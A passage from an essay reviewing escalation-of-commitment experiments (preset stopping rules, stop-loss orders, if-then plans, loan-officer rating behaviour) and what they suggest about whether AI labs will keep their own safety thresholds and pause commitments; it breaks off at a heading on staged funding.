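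The small stakes are a bigger problem, and they could distort the results in either direction. In the study of anger and confidence, 68 per cent of participants never abandoned their failing project, but the researchers warned that this figure might be too high because nobody was investing their own money. But a student who quits an imaginary project doesn't lose a job, shares or standing among colleagues, so experiments may understate how hard it is for an executive to back out in public. The experiments are more useful for showing whether a promise might make a lab persist or withdraw than for estimating the strength of that effect.

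Among a lab's audiences, investors and customers may care most about the next model, while safety researchers and some officials care more about the promise to halt. If people adjust to the audience in front of them, a lab's decision may depend on who is present when its leaders judge the test results. By analogy with the experiment on reassurance, a competitor's promise not to exploit a pause could also make it easier for a lab to stop.

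Stronger public penalties for breaking a promise to halt would not necessarily make labs stop more often, because labs that expect those penalties can write vaguer promises. Leaders similarly avoid threats that they might later have to withdraw.

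## Do stopping rules set in advance work?

The two best-known studies of this question have conflicting results. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to leave losing projects and found that minimum targets set in advance were among the three most effective. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives committed to their own stopping rule when they launched a new product. When the product failed, the rule did little to make them drop it.

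An AI lab that writes its own safety framework is in much the same position as those executives, so it matters why the results differ. Later experiments partly explain the difference. Who wrote the rule seems to matter less than whether someone still has to decide to follow it after bad news arrives.

### The two studies

Simonson and Staw looked for ways to make decision-makers respond more to evidence that a project was losing. Two of their three best techniques reduce people's need to justify themselves, one by making a bad outcome less threatening and the other by judging people on how they reached a decision instead of on the result. The third, setting a minimum target, doesn't reduce that need, so a manager may still want to defend the project. But everyone knows beforehand what performance would count as failure, and that missing the target should lead to a change of policy.

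In 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the part of the 1992 study about judging people by process or by results, keeping as close as they could to the original materials and procedure. They found no effect, either in that experiment or in a second one with more participants and a stronger treatment. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* entry lists this as the only replication of the 1992 study and records it as a failure. The replication did not cover minimum targets, so the finding that matters most for safety frameworks still rests on the original study.

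Boulding and colleagues studied executives, who were closer to the real job. The executives decided whether to launch a new product, later learned that it was doing badly, and then chose whether to keep it on the market. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006), a follow-up, reports some of the earlier study's results. In the control condition 27 of 41 managers dropped the product, but in other conditions between 45 and 100 per cent kept it. All 20 academic experts who looked at the financial information chose to stop. Armstrong and colleagues had objected that Staw's students could defend either choice, but the experts' agreement largely removes that objection here.

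Boulding and colleagues then tried five ways of helping the executives to stop. Giving them better information did not greatly reduce their bias towards continuing, and neither did having them commit to their own stopping rule at launch. Some ignored the rule they had stated. Setting a rule for the executives in advance worked better, as did giving the decision about stopping to someone new.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both found that a preset limit can help, and the limits that failed in 1997 were those managers had written for themselves. This might suggest that someone else should write the rule, but that conclusion may be too hasty.

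### Who sets the limit

An accounting experiment found the opposite. *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (Cheng and colleagues, 2003) tested whether it matters who sets a hurdle rate, the lowest return a company will accept from a project. Some managers set their own rate, some received one from the organisation and some had none. Managers who set their own escalated significantly less. The researchers had expected the organisation's rate to be effective too, but it was not.

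Strictness may explain part of this. Managers who chose their own rate set it above the average return on their investments, so a mediocre project would fail the test. People may also feel more bound by a number they picked themselves. But the executives in the 1997 study had picked their own rules too, and some of them still ignored what they had written.

A limit imposed from above can even backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students a version of the case that Boulding and his colleagues had used, about a company that makes vehicle emission valves. A new valve had been on the market for two years and was doing worse than planned, and the students decided whether to keep it. About half had read that its market share must be at least 25 per cent. The share was 25.25 per cent after one year and 23.75 after two, just below the minimum.

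Liang then ran a harsher version with 129 students, in which the floor was 10 per cent and the share fell from 11 to 9.5 per cent. The table shows the percentage of each group that kept the valve.

| Floor | The student's role | With the floor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | Launched the valve | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 25 per cent | Took over from someone else | 68.8 | 35.5 |
| 10 per cent | Launched the valve | 65 | 60 |
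| 10 per cent | Took over from someone else | 56 | 25 |

Across both roles, 72.6 per cent of students with the 25 per cent floor kept the valve, compared with 50.8 per cent of those without one. In the harsher version the figures were 60 and 42.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the effect came from students who had inherited the valve. Without a floor, they were much more likely to drop it than the students who had launched it. With a floor, the gap was too small to be statistically significant, so the floor removed most of the advantage of bringing in someone new.

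Liang's explanation is that the floor became a target. People try harder as they near a goal, and a share of 23.75 per cent looks poor against the company's original hopes but respectable against a floor of 25 per cent. Students who had a floor did rate the valve's results as less bad, and thought the company's objective was easier to reach.

The result may hold only for near misses. In both versions the valve fell short by a twentieth of the floor, and Liang did not test a larger shortfall. A valve with 12 per cent of the market and a floor of 25 per cent might have had fewer defenders. The groups were also small, with about 30 students each in the first version.

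Limits that people set for themselves worked in one of these studies and failed in another, and so did limits set by others. Who sets a limit therefore can't alone explain whether it works.

### How far people can bend the evidence

Another possibility is that the executives meant to follow their rules but came to see the facts differently. Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. They recruited 142 people, about two-thirds of them full-time business students and the rest mid-level managers on an executive course, and gave them the valve company's original decision of whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery for the new valve. An analyst told them in a report that market share would account for 70 per cent of the product's financial success, the main competitor's response for 22 per cent and market growth for 8 per cent.

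Two years later in the case, market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The market had grown faster than expected, there was no news about the competitor, and the company's sales and research staff were happy with the product. The analyst now valued the valve's future earnings at much less than the company was certain to get by selling the equipment. The study's researchers excluded 12 people who had not launched the valve or whose forecasts implied that they would not have. Of the remaining 130, 68 kept the valve.

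Some participants had made the launch decision themselves and read that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others had only given anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, and had then spent two years on a different project. The first group kept the valve more often, as Staw would have predicted. But once the researchers controlled for each participant's beliefs about the valve's prospects, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

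Those beliefs depended too much on first impressions. Participants who had been optimistic at launch rated the same market share more favourably two years later. They also changed how much importance they gave each factor. The new information didn't affect the importance of market share, so a participant who had given it 70 points out of 100 should have given it 70 again. Instead, for each point by which participants lowered their rating of a factor, they cut its importance by about 2.2 points out of 100, so a factor counted for less when the news about it was worse.

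A rule such as "stop if the product is failing" is not much use to someone whose judgement has drifted, because they have to use that judgement to decide whether the product is failing. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommended stopping rules based on objective data. They also suggested giving the decision to someone with no earlier beliefs about the project, and making decision-makers write down how they might be wrong.

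The support for the first two suggestions is mixed. Most of Liang's students kept the valve even though they had an objective number that made it hard to deny the valve had missed its floor. On new decision-makers, the 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and FORRT records the replication as mixed.

### What happens when the limit is reached

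In trading, a computer can carry out a stopping rule. A stop-loss order is an instruction to a broker to sell an asset if its price falls to a stated level. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, used such orders to separate the effect of choosing a limit from the effect of having it carried out automatically.

Their 72 participants, at the University of Konstanz, traded six imaginary assets over about 30 rounds. In each round, each asset's price either rose by 6 per cent or fell by 5 per cent. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, from 40 to 60 per cent, but participants did not know which asset had which chance. The best asset gained 1.6 per cent a round on average and the worst lost 0.6 per cent, so a falling price was a sign that a participant had bought a bad one.

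Real investors tend to sell assets that have risen and hold on to those that have fallen, a habit that economists call the disposition effect. Researchers commonly measure it as follows:

- disposition effect = (share of chances to sell at a gain that the person took) − (share of chances to sell at a loss that the person took)

One group in Konstanz could only buy and sell by hand. A second group also set a lower and an upper price limit for each asset, and the computer sold the asset if its price reached either limit. They could move these limits in any round, or set them so far away that they would never apply. A third group set limits in the same way, but the computer only told them when the price had reached one, and they decided whether to sell.

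| Group | Chances taken to sell at a gain | Chances taken to sell at a loss | Disposition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.1% | 5.9% | 0.082 |
| Limits with automatic sale | 14.6% | 25.2% | −0.106 |
| Limits with a reminder | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.088 |

People with automatic sales sold at a loss a quarter of the times they could, at least four times the rate in the other groups. Reminding people when the price reached a level they had chosen had no effect. Participants who had sold automatically could have bought the asset back immediately at the same price, but didn't.

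This is the cleanest test of the competing explanations, because both groups with limits wrote their own and the price was not open to dispute. The groups differed in whether the sale went ahead by default or someone had to choose it. Like the reminder group, the executives in the 1997 study had their own rule but still had to apply it. Psychologists have tried to get a similar effect without a machine by having people make if-then plans, which link a situation to a response.

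Seven of the 22 people whom Fischbacher and colleagues analysed in the automatic group never set a limit, and their disposition effect was also negative, though it did not differ significantly from that of the group without limits. Having the option may therefore have changed how people thought about losses, apart from any sales it triggered. The automatic limits also only partly corrected people's trading. Someone who always held the asset with the highest price, which is the best strategy for a person who doesn't mind risk, would have had a disposition effect between −1 and about −0.6.

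### Moving the limit

A weakness of automatic limits is that people can change them. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues studied about 190,000 traders in more than 150 countries who used the same online broker. The broker required a loss limit and a gain limit for each new position. Most traders planned to get out after a fairly small loss and to wait for a larger gain.

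They then did the reverse. After losses they moved the loss limit further away, and when prices rose they sold before reaching the gain limit. By the time they closed their positions, the vast majority had gain limits smaller than their loss limits. The records include no customers without limits, who might have done worse, so they don't show that the limits were useless. But many traders evidently felt free to adjust the limit when it was about to cost them money.

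The participants in Konstanz could also move their limits, and automatic sales still made a large difference. Perhaps people have less reason to move a limit in a session of about an hour, with average earnings of 17 euros, than when they are losing their own savings over days or weeks.

A simple gamble shows why a stopping rule is attractive and what people lose by abandoning it. Suppose someone can bet $10 on a fair coin up to three times. They plan to stop after the first loss but actually stop after the first win.

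| Chance | Stop after the first loss | Stop after the first win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −$10 | +$10 |
| 1 in 4 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 in 8 | +$10 | −$10 |
| 1 in 8 | +$30 | −$30 |

Both strategies break even on average. The first caps the loss at $10 and leaves a small chance of a large win, which people tend to overvalue. The second carries a small chance of a large loss. People can end up following the second without wanting to, because each further loss hurts less than the one before, as in Thaler's story of the football game. A person who has just lost $10 therefore feels little reason to stop betting.

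Heimer and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with 2,621 people, who could accept or refuse a series of fair bets. More than 80 per cent of those who had to state limits before betting planned to quit sooner after losses than after gains. On average, they set gain limits more than three times as large as their loss limits. People who bet without stating limits were more likely to stop after winning.

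The researchers then compared binding limits with limits that people could ignore. Binding limits had made more people willing to start betting, and non-binding limits had the same effect. But most people with non-binding limits departed from their plans much as they would have with no limit at all. Non-binding limits therefore led some people to take risks they would otherwise have refused, without getting them to stop.

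### Good reasons to break a limit

Keeping to a limit can also be a mistake. In 1995 the psychologist Chip Heath argued that people control their spending with mental budgets. They decide how much a project deserves, track what they have spent on it, and become reluctant to continue once the budget runs out. On this account, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or when the costs are hard to track. But a budget can make them quit too early.

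Suppose a company has spent all of the $10 million it budgeted for a product. Another $1 million would finish the product, which would then bring in $4 million. A manager who stops to keep to the budget gives up a $3 million gain. This is the sunk cost error in reverse, because the manager treats past spending as a reason to stop.

A stopping rule is only as good as the information available when someone wrote it, so there has to be a way to override it. But people who want to carry on can usually find a reason that sounds like new information. In the valve cases, participants could point to fast market growth, enthusiastic colleagues or a temporary price war. None of these reasons outweighed the bad news in the 2006 experiment, where the guaranteed price of the equipment was enough to determine the right choice.

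None of these experiments directly tested whether the 1992 and 1997 results differ because the executives could find more reasons to abandon their rules. The reminder group in Konstanz also suggests that people don't need much of an excuse. Its members were told only that the price had reached their limit, and they still held on.

### A lab that writes, interprets and amends its own rule

Cheng and colleagues found that managers could set themselves a demanding standard and benefit from it, so labs writing their own thresholds is the concern that the experiments support least. But a lab may have a stronger motive than those managers to be lenient, because a strict threshold can delay a product it already plans to sell.

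Interpretation is a bigger problem, since a capability threshold leaves more room for judgement than a market share or a price. If a lab's staff behave like the participants in the valve study, those who already believe a model is safe will give less weight to whichever test came out badly. They could do this without hiding or lying about a result. A lab could make this easier to notice by writing down, before testing begins, how much each kind of evidence will count.

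Liang's finding suggests that models close to a capability threshold need particular care. The threshold is a ceiling rather than a floor, so the equivalent of the valve with 23.75 per cent of the market is a model slightly above it, which reviewers may be inclined to treat as nearly acceptable. Reviewers from outside the lab might do the same, since the floor most affected the students who had inherited the valve. The analogy is loose because those students wanted to reach a goal, and staying below a danger level may not motivate people as strongly.

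Another difference is that a stop-loss order triggers a sale automatically at the limit, while a worrying result under a safety framework may lead only to a meeting of senior staff, much like the Konstanz reminder. The nearest equivalent to an automatic sale is a process that blocks release until a named person confirms that the required safeguards are in place.

Even this would be weaker than a stop-loss order, because that person would still have to interpret the evidence. The traders in Konstanz could also reverse a mistaken sale without loss by buying the asset straight back. A lab cannot recover the months it loses to a mistaken halt, and if its threshold measures the wrong thing, an automatic rule will apply it anyway. This is an argument for letting labs amend their policies.

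The traders at the online broker could also do this. They chose sensible limits when they had nothing at stake and loosened them once they were losing. A lab that changes a threshold before it has seen a model's results may be correcting a mistake in the policy. If it makes the same change after the model has come close to the threshold, outsiders have more reason to suspect that it is doing what the traders did.

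The finding that loose limits encourage people to start taking risks could matter more for AI than anything that happens at the threshold. Employees might agree to build a more dangerous model because they expect the company to stop in time, and officials might put off regulation for the same reason. This is a conjecture, because the people in the experiments relied on their own limits, not a company's. If it is right, a pause commitment that a lab can easily rewrite may expose the public to more risk than no commitment at all.

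## Do if-then plans help people abandon a failing course?

The traders in Konstanz sold losing assets when a computer did it for them, but not when it only reminded them of the limit they had chosen. People can try to get some of the computer's reliability by forming an implementation intention, a personal plan of the form "if situation S arises, I will do R". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the idea in 1993 and co-wrote the three main papers that apply it to escalation. These papers give some evidence that such plans help people respond to failure, but the effects are uneven and the participants had little to lose by changing course.

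### How the plans work

Gollwitzer distinguished these plans from goals, which leave people to decide later when to act. Someone whose goal is to eat more fruit could make that decision in advance by planning, "if I want a snack, I will eat an apple first."

In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021) describe two processes that seem to make if-then plans work. People who have made a plan more readily notice the situation it specifies. They also come to associate that situation with the planned response, so they begin the response with little further thought.

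If-then plans can make people more likely to miss things they haven't planned for. In one experiment that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 56 students listened to a recorded story and typed the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. All of them knew that "mouse" and "Laura" would come up, but only some had made an if-then plan for each word. On average, the planners caught these two words 21.4 times and the other students 19.7 times. But the planners caught only 10.6 of the remaining five-letter words, compared with 12.4 for the other students.

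In another experiment, people made more mistakes with shapes that resembled the one they had planned for but needed a different response. A lab's capability threshold could have either weakness, if a danger takes a form the lab did not describe or a harmless result resembles the one it feared.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of if-then plans and found benefits for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The plans helped more when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone, but one method of correcting for bias reduced the overall figure to 0.15.

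Effects outside the laboratory can be small. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, researchers assigned some of 287,228 registered Democrats to get a call prompting them to plan when and how they would vote. Turnout was 43.8 per cent in that group and 42.9 per cent among people assigned no call, although the callers never reached many of those assigned a call.

### Plans to act and plans to reflect

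Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen compared two kinds of plan in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (2007). At the University of Hamburg, 183 people took what they believed was a general knowledge test. Each chose a strategy of seeing one, two or three questions at a time and justified the choice to the experimenter in writing. Earlier research had shown that justifying a choice makes people reluctant to change it.

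One group then started the test immediately. A second repeated a goal to themselves, "I will only work with the best strategy!" The other two repeated the goal and added a plan for what to do if they received disappointing feedback. One planned to switch strategy, and the other to "think about how things have been going".

The test had 20 screens of questions. The researchers invented all the scores, and participants' choice of strategy did not affect their scores. Participants saw that they had gained points on five of the first ten screens. They completed the other ten while waiting for a report on the first ten, and the computer told some of them that they had gained points on nine of these later screens and others that they had gained points on one. The report then placed their first ten screens at about the 65th percentile, between "moderate" and "poor" on the scale provided. Participants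 could now keep their strategy or change it.

The table shows the percentage of each group that switched.

| What participants had repeated | After recent bad results | After recent good results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 32 |
| The goal | 39 | 36 |
| The goal and a plan to switch | 58 | 57 |
| The goal and a plan to think | 70 | 35 |

After bad results, people with either plan switched more often than people without one. After good results, only people with the plan to switch did so more often. They had already decided how to respond to a disappointing report, so they didn't need to weigh it against the nine good screens. People who had planned to think reviewed how things had been going and saw a recent run of success, and most of them stayed, like the people with no plan.

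In an earlier pilot study, Henderson and colleagues found that people who planned to switch strategies did so more often than others, although they were no more dissatisfied with their strategy. If that is right, a plan to act can work without people admitting a mistake, which self-justification makes difficult.

The people who stayed may not have been wrong. The report covered only the first ten screens, and the later improvement could have been a sign that the strategy had begun to work. Henderson and colleagues recommend planning to reflect when recent signs are a good guide to the future, and planning to act when they are not. A firm plan protects people from false hope, but it also makes them ignore real signs of improvement.

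Each percentage is based on only 22 to 24 people. The test of whether recent results changed the effect of planning to think fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), although the drop from 70 to 35 per cent was significant on its own. People who planned to switch may also have been obeying the experimenter who gave them the sentence. Even so, more than four in ten of them kept their strategy shortly after telling themselves they would change it.

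A second experiment tested the two plans with and without time pressure. At New York University, 48 people imagined commuting to a new job. They chose to travel by bus, train or car, and justified the choice to an imaginary boss. In the story, they arrived late on half of the first ten days and on seven of the next ten, and the boss then complained. Half the participants had 5.5 seconds to say how likely they were to keep travelling the same way, and the others had no time limit.

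Henderson and colleagues converted the answers to a seven-point scale on which a higher number meant a person was more likely to change. Among people who had planned to switch, the average was 4.5 without time pressure and 6.7 with it. Among people who had planned to think, it was 4.6 without pressure and 4.1 with it, not a significant difference. The researchers think stress makes people quicker to give a simple response they have ready, but does not help them carry out a complicated one.

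Each condition had just 12 people, so the experiment only suggests which plan stands up better to pressure. It can't show whether either plan is better than no plan, because everyone had one of the two.

### Taking an outsider's view

Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, tested a plan to adopt a point of view. They divided 117 students into 39 groups of three, and each group played a city council committee funding a kindergarten. Over three rounds, the news about the kindergarten went from all good to mostly bad, including oil in the sandbox. In every round the kindergarten needed at least half of the available budget to continue as planned, and any money the committee held back would go to other public works, such as maintaining schools and hospitals.

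All the groups resolved to judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. Some specified when they would do this by beginning the resolution with "If we are about to make an investment decision". These groups cut their spending in the second and third rounds, while the groups with the plain resolution kept theirs high. The difference is large for such a small change in wording, and it comes from 39 groups.

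In a second experiment, with 46 groups, the researchers made clear that spending less would only delay the kindergarten. Groups with the if-then plan held their spending steady as the news got worse, while groups with no goal and groups with only the goal of deciding well increased theirs. In the last round, the groups with the plan spent significantly less than those with no goal, but not significantly less than those with only the goal.

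No group in either experiment spent less than half the budget, so nobody gave up on the kindergarten. Wieber and colleagues think this was reasonable, because nothing in the story suggested that the project was bound to fail. The if-then plan stopped groups from overspending on a troubled project, but the experiments do not show whether it would have helped them abandon a hopeless one.

### Planning to think harder

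Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, used a more general plan to "deliberate thoroughly" if the situation looked unfavourable. In their first experiment, 83 people worked through a version of Staw's case about the company with two divisions. Planners who received bad news put less of the second sum into their chosen division than the other three groups combined.

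A plan to deliberate should make people respond more to bad news than to good, but the plan's effect did not differ significantly between people who received bad news and those who received good news (p = 0.57). Doerflinger and colleagues accept that the safer reading is that planners invested less regardless of the news, though even that difference was not quite significant.

They then turned to poker, which has calculable odds and can be played for real money. Participants began each hand with 310 points and could see their computer opponent's cards. Five shared cards lay face down, and revealing them in turn cost 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 points. A player who folded kept any unspent points. A player who revealed all five cards received 620 points for a win and nothing for a loss.

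Before the last card, a player has spent 150 points and has 160 left. If q is the chance of losing, and draws are ignored, the choice is:

- fold: 160
- pay for the last card: 620 × (1 − q)

Paying is better when q is below about 74 per cent. The 150 points already spent, like the lab's $900 million, do not affect which option is better.

In the first poker experiment, 63 students played 40 hands each. Some had planned to deliberate when the situation looked unfavourable, and the others had planned to decide "quickly and spontaneously". Both groups became less willing to pay as their chance of losing rose, but the deliberators' willingness fell faster. Each rise of ten percentage points in that chance cut the odds of paying by an estimated 37 per cent for deliberators and 28 per cent for the others.

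The second poker experiment had 102 participants, about half of them still at school, and included a group with no plan. People who had planned to deliberate again followed the odds more closely than people who had planned to be spontaneous, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The group with no plan fell in between. The significant difference was between two opposite plans, so neither poker experiment shows that planning to deliberate is better than having no plan.

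Reflection seems to have worked better in poker than it did in Hamburg when results had been good, possibly because the poker players had the relevant evidence in front of them, while the people in Hamburg had a recent run of good results to think about.

### When keeping to the plan costs money

Bieleke and colleagues also describe three 2017 experiments by Legrand and others that tested whether people stick to if-then plans when doing so becomes unpleasant. Across these experiments, 240 students matched cards by colour as quickly as they could. Some had only this goal, while others had planned to press the key as soon as they saw a matching card. One matching card always appeared before the rest. Choosing it was the fastest way to respond but brought a penalty.

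The table shows how often participants chose that card, as a percentage, in the first and last quarters of each experiment.

| Penalty | Goal only, first quarter | Goal only, last quarter | If-then plan, first quarter | If-then plan, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 73.6 | 60.2 | 72.4 | 70.0 |
| Extra key presses | 73.4 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| Loss of money | 59.9 | 39.0 | 72.1 | 30.5 |

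People with a plan tolerated the noise and the extra work better than people without one. When the card cost them money, those with a plan gave up on it, and their rate fell further than that of people who had only a goal.

Bieleke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that people do not keep blindly following a plan once it costs too much. It is less reassuring for a promise to halt, where the planned response is to stop and stopping costs money. The flexibility that lets people drop a bad plan could also let a lab abandon a sound commitment to halt.

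### From a personal plan to a company's promise

A lab's if-then commitment has the same grammar as an implementation intention, but the circumstances are very different.

| | Plans in the escalation experiments | A lab's if-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Usually a plain report or a fixed moment | Test results that experts may dispute |
| Audience | People repeated the plan silently or wrote it down for a researcher | The company publishes it |
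| Who makes the plan | One person or three students | A company with many teams |
| Response | Clicking a button, giving a rating or spending less | Delaying a release or halting training |
| Time from plan to response | Minutes | Months or years |

The other differences may matter more than the gap in time. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women at a rural English medical practice, some of whom planned when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Within three months, 92 per cent of the planners had attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others. But both groups already wanted to be screened, and each planner carried out her own plan. A lab's commitment may fall to other people to carry out, because those who wrote it may have left by the time a dangerous model arrives.

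Groups can also make if-then plans. In *How can we master the 2020 Coronavirus pandemic?*, Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer describe an experiment in which 28 groups of three had to pool what each member knew to find the best option. Some groups made an if-then plan to review the advantages of the options they were about to reject. These groups solved 12 per cent of the problems, while groups that had the same intention but not in if-then form solved none.

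Those students sat together in one room. In a company, the staff who run the tests see the cue, but executives control the response. No one person's mental habit can link the two, so the company has to rely on a written procedure, which people can delay or reinterpret in ways they can't with a reflex.

These experiments cannot show the effect of publishing a plan, because students who broke a silent resolution did not face the public penalty that a lab might face for breaking a published plan.

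The analogy with AI labs is weakest because a lab's cue can be disputed and its response is costly. If-then plans depend on people recognising the situation, but Anthropic could not tell from its biology tests whether its models were dangerous. Henderson and colleagues left ambiguous feedback to future research, noting that escalation tends to be stronger when signs of failure are subtle. Doerflinger's cue, a situation that "looks unfavorable", is the closest to a lab's, because people had to judge for themselves whether it had arisen. In the investment task, that plan did not clearly make people more responsive to bad news.

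The larger problem is probably that a lab would lose something by following its plan. Nobody in Hamburg lost anything by changing strategy, and in the one set of experiments where following a plan cost money, most people stopped following it. The two problems also make each other worse, since people who would lose by responding have a motive to dispute the cue. Sheeran and colleagues found that plans work better for people who are highly motivated to reach the goal, so plans may do little for a lab whose leaders would prefer to release the model.

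Despite these differences, the contrast between planning to act and planning to reflect is the finding that applies best to companies, because its explanation does not depend on an automatic response in one person's head. If a company promises to review the situation when a model reaches a threshold, its staff can cite everything that has gone well, such as a year without serious incidents. If it promises to halt, those successes do not count against halting unless the company changes the rule. The experiment on time pressure suggests that a promise to reflect may also be weaker than a promise to act when a launch date is close.

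One experiment in Hamburg and an imagined commuting scenario with 48 participants are still limited evidence for this. A lab that promises to act may also halt over a false alarm, the same risk that made the Hamburg result hard to interpret. It could reduce that risk by halting first and reviewing the evidence afterwards, but none of these experiments tested a plan that combined the two.

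## What happens to preset limits inside real organisations?

Banks use a kind of if-then commitment when they lend to businesses. The loan officer who manages the bank's dealings with a company regularly rates how likely it is to repay. If the rating gets bad enough, the bank steps in, perhaps by watching the loan more closely or giving it to someone else. This depends on the judgement of an officer who may not want the bank to step in.

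### Loan officers who withheld bad ratings

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending at a bank that was trying to stop its officers from continuing to back companies with worsening prospects. Unlike most of the experiments, it covered decisions people made at work with a bank's money.

The bank tried monitoring its decision-makers more closely and changing who made the decisions, and both reduced escalation. This is stronger evidence for bringing in a new decision-maker than the laboratory studies, whose results were mixed.

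However, some officers responded to the prospect of intervention by resisting downgrades, and they increased their commitment to the borrowers concerned. McNamara and colleagues call this "intervention avoidance".

A rating at such a bank describes the borrower and also determines whether the bank will intervene. An officer can keep control of a loan by rating the borrower more favourably, so the policy may never reach the loans that most need it. The policy may also look more successful than it is, because the loans that officers protected do not show up as problems. Declaring that a model has reached a capability threshold likewise describes the model and determines whether the lab must act, and the lab with the $900 million model kept quiet for much the same reason that these officers inflated their ratings.

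Some officers may have persuaded themselves that the company would recover, which would be motivated reasoning rather than dishonesty. The bank also did not choose at random which loans received extra attention, so those loans may have differed from the rest to begin with.

### What it costs to report bad news

A bank in Argentina provides a cleaner test because it recommended that no officer keep a borrower for more than three years. This guideline affected when someone new would look at an officer's loans, and officers knew roughly when that might happen. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses the bank's records on small and medium-sized businesses. Officers rated every borrower each month from 1, the safest, to 5.

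Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies. During the first two years, the officers became more optimistic than the other banks, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when a handover was close.

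The same improvement appeared among borrowers who stayed with their officer, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history did not show this pattern. The officers apparently knew, or could have found out, more than they had been reporting.

The bank's loan officers had good reason to keep quiet about bad news. Hertzberg and colleagues measured each officer's standing by how many companies the bank gave them to manage. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year ended up with 15 per cent fewer companies. Downgrading one in the first six months did no harm, presumably because nobody blamed a newcomer for the problem. Bad news did two to four times as much damage to an officer's career when a successor exposed it as when the officer reported it.

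These figures imply a rough rule for when to confess. Let c be the career cost of reporting a problem oneself, k the number of times larger the cost is if a successor exposes it, and p the chance that a successor does. An officer who cares only about their career should report the problem when:

- c < p × k × c, which means p > 1/k

If being exposed is four times as bad as confessing, confessing is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. If it is only twice as bad, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

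Career concerns seem to have mattered more than self-justification. A need to justify past decisions would not normally fade as rotation approached, and the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were probably secure, did not change their reporting as it came near. Self-justification could still explain part of the pattern, which was stronger among officers who had arranged more lending and so had more past decisions to defend.

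*Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, found that mandatory rotation made performance worse in some circumstances. When ratings rest on impressions that nobody can verify, the bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so officers may put in less effort.

People can still influence the result when a numerical cut-off replaces judgement. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined loans that a bank approved on recorded facts alone. The bank rewarded officers for the volume they lent. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers often tried again with altered entries, and loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. A lab could similarly rerun a safety test under slightly different conditions and rely on the most reassuring run.

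### When everyone already knows the bad news

Loan officers could withhold bad ratings because they knew more than their employer. Dunegan and colleagues tested how employees behave when the bad news is not in doubt. Their 123 participants worked for an international engineering firm and made an imaginary decision based on a story that the firm's management had helped to write.

Participants played the general manager of one of the firm's divisions. The division had spent $60,000 of the $100,000 it had set aside to win a $1 million order, but the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. Participants could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 per cent chance of recovering the whole $100,000.

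Half of the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. They also read either that the decision had shown good judgement or that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many continued and, on average, the lowest chance of success at which they said they would spend the money.

| Who authorised the spending | Verdict on the decision | Number who continued | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
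|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 | 29.1% |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 | 48.6% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 | 40.9% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 | 39.6% |

Stopping loses $60,000 for certain. Continuing loses $100,000 if it fails and nothing if it succeeds, so it loses less on average only when the chance of success is above 40 per cent. People who had taken over from a predecessor were almost exactly right on average, but people judging their own decision were too willing to continue after praise and too reluctant after criticism.

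Staw and Ross had advised companies to tell managers that a failed decision was reasonable at the time, so that they would feel free to abandon it. In this experiment, that reassurance made people persist. The wording of the options may have contributed, because the reassured group read about saving $40,000 and the criticised group read about accepting a loss of $60,000. But people usually gamble more when they are trying to avoid a loss, and here the criticised group gambled less.

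Criticism made the engineering firm's employees more willing to give up on a failing project, while fear for their careers made the Argentine officers hide problems. One likely reason is that the employees were told about the lost order as a fact, while the officers could keep bad news to themselves. If so, an organisation that is hard on failure will more easily end projects that everyone knows are failing, but its staff will report fewer problems.

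### Funding in stages

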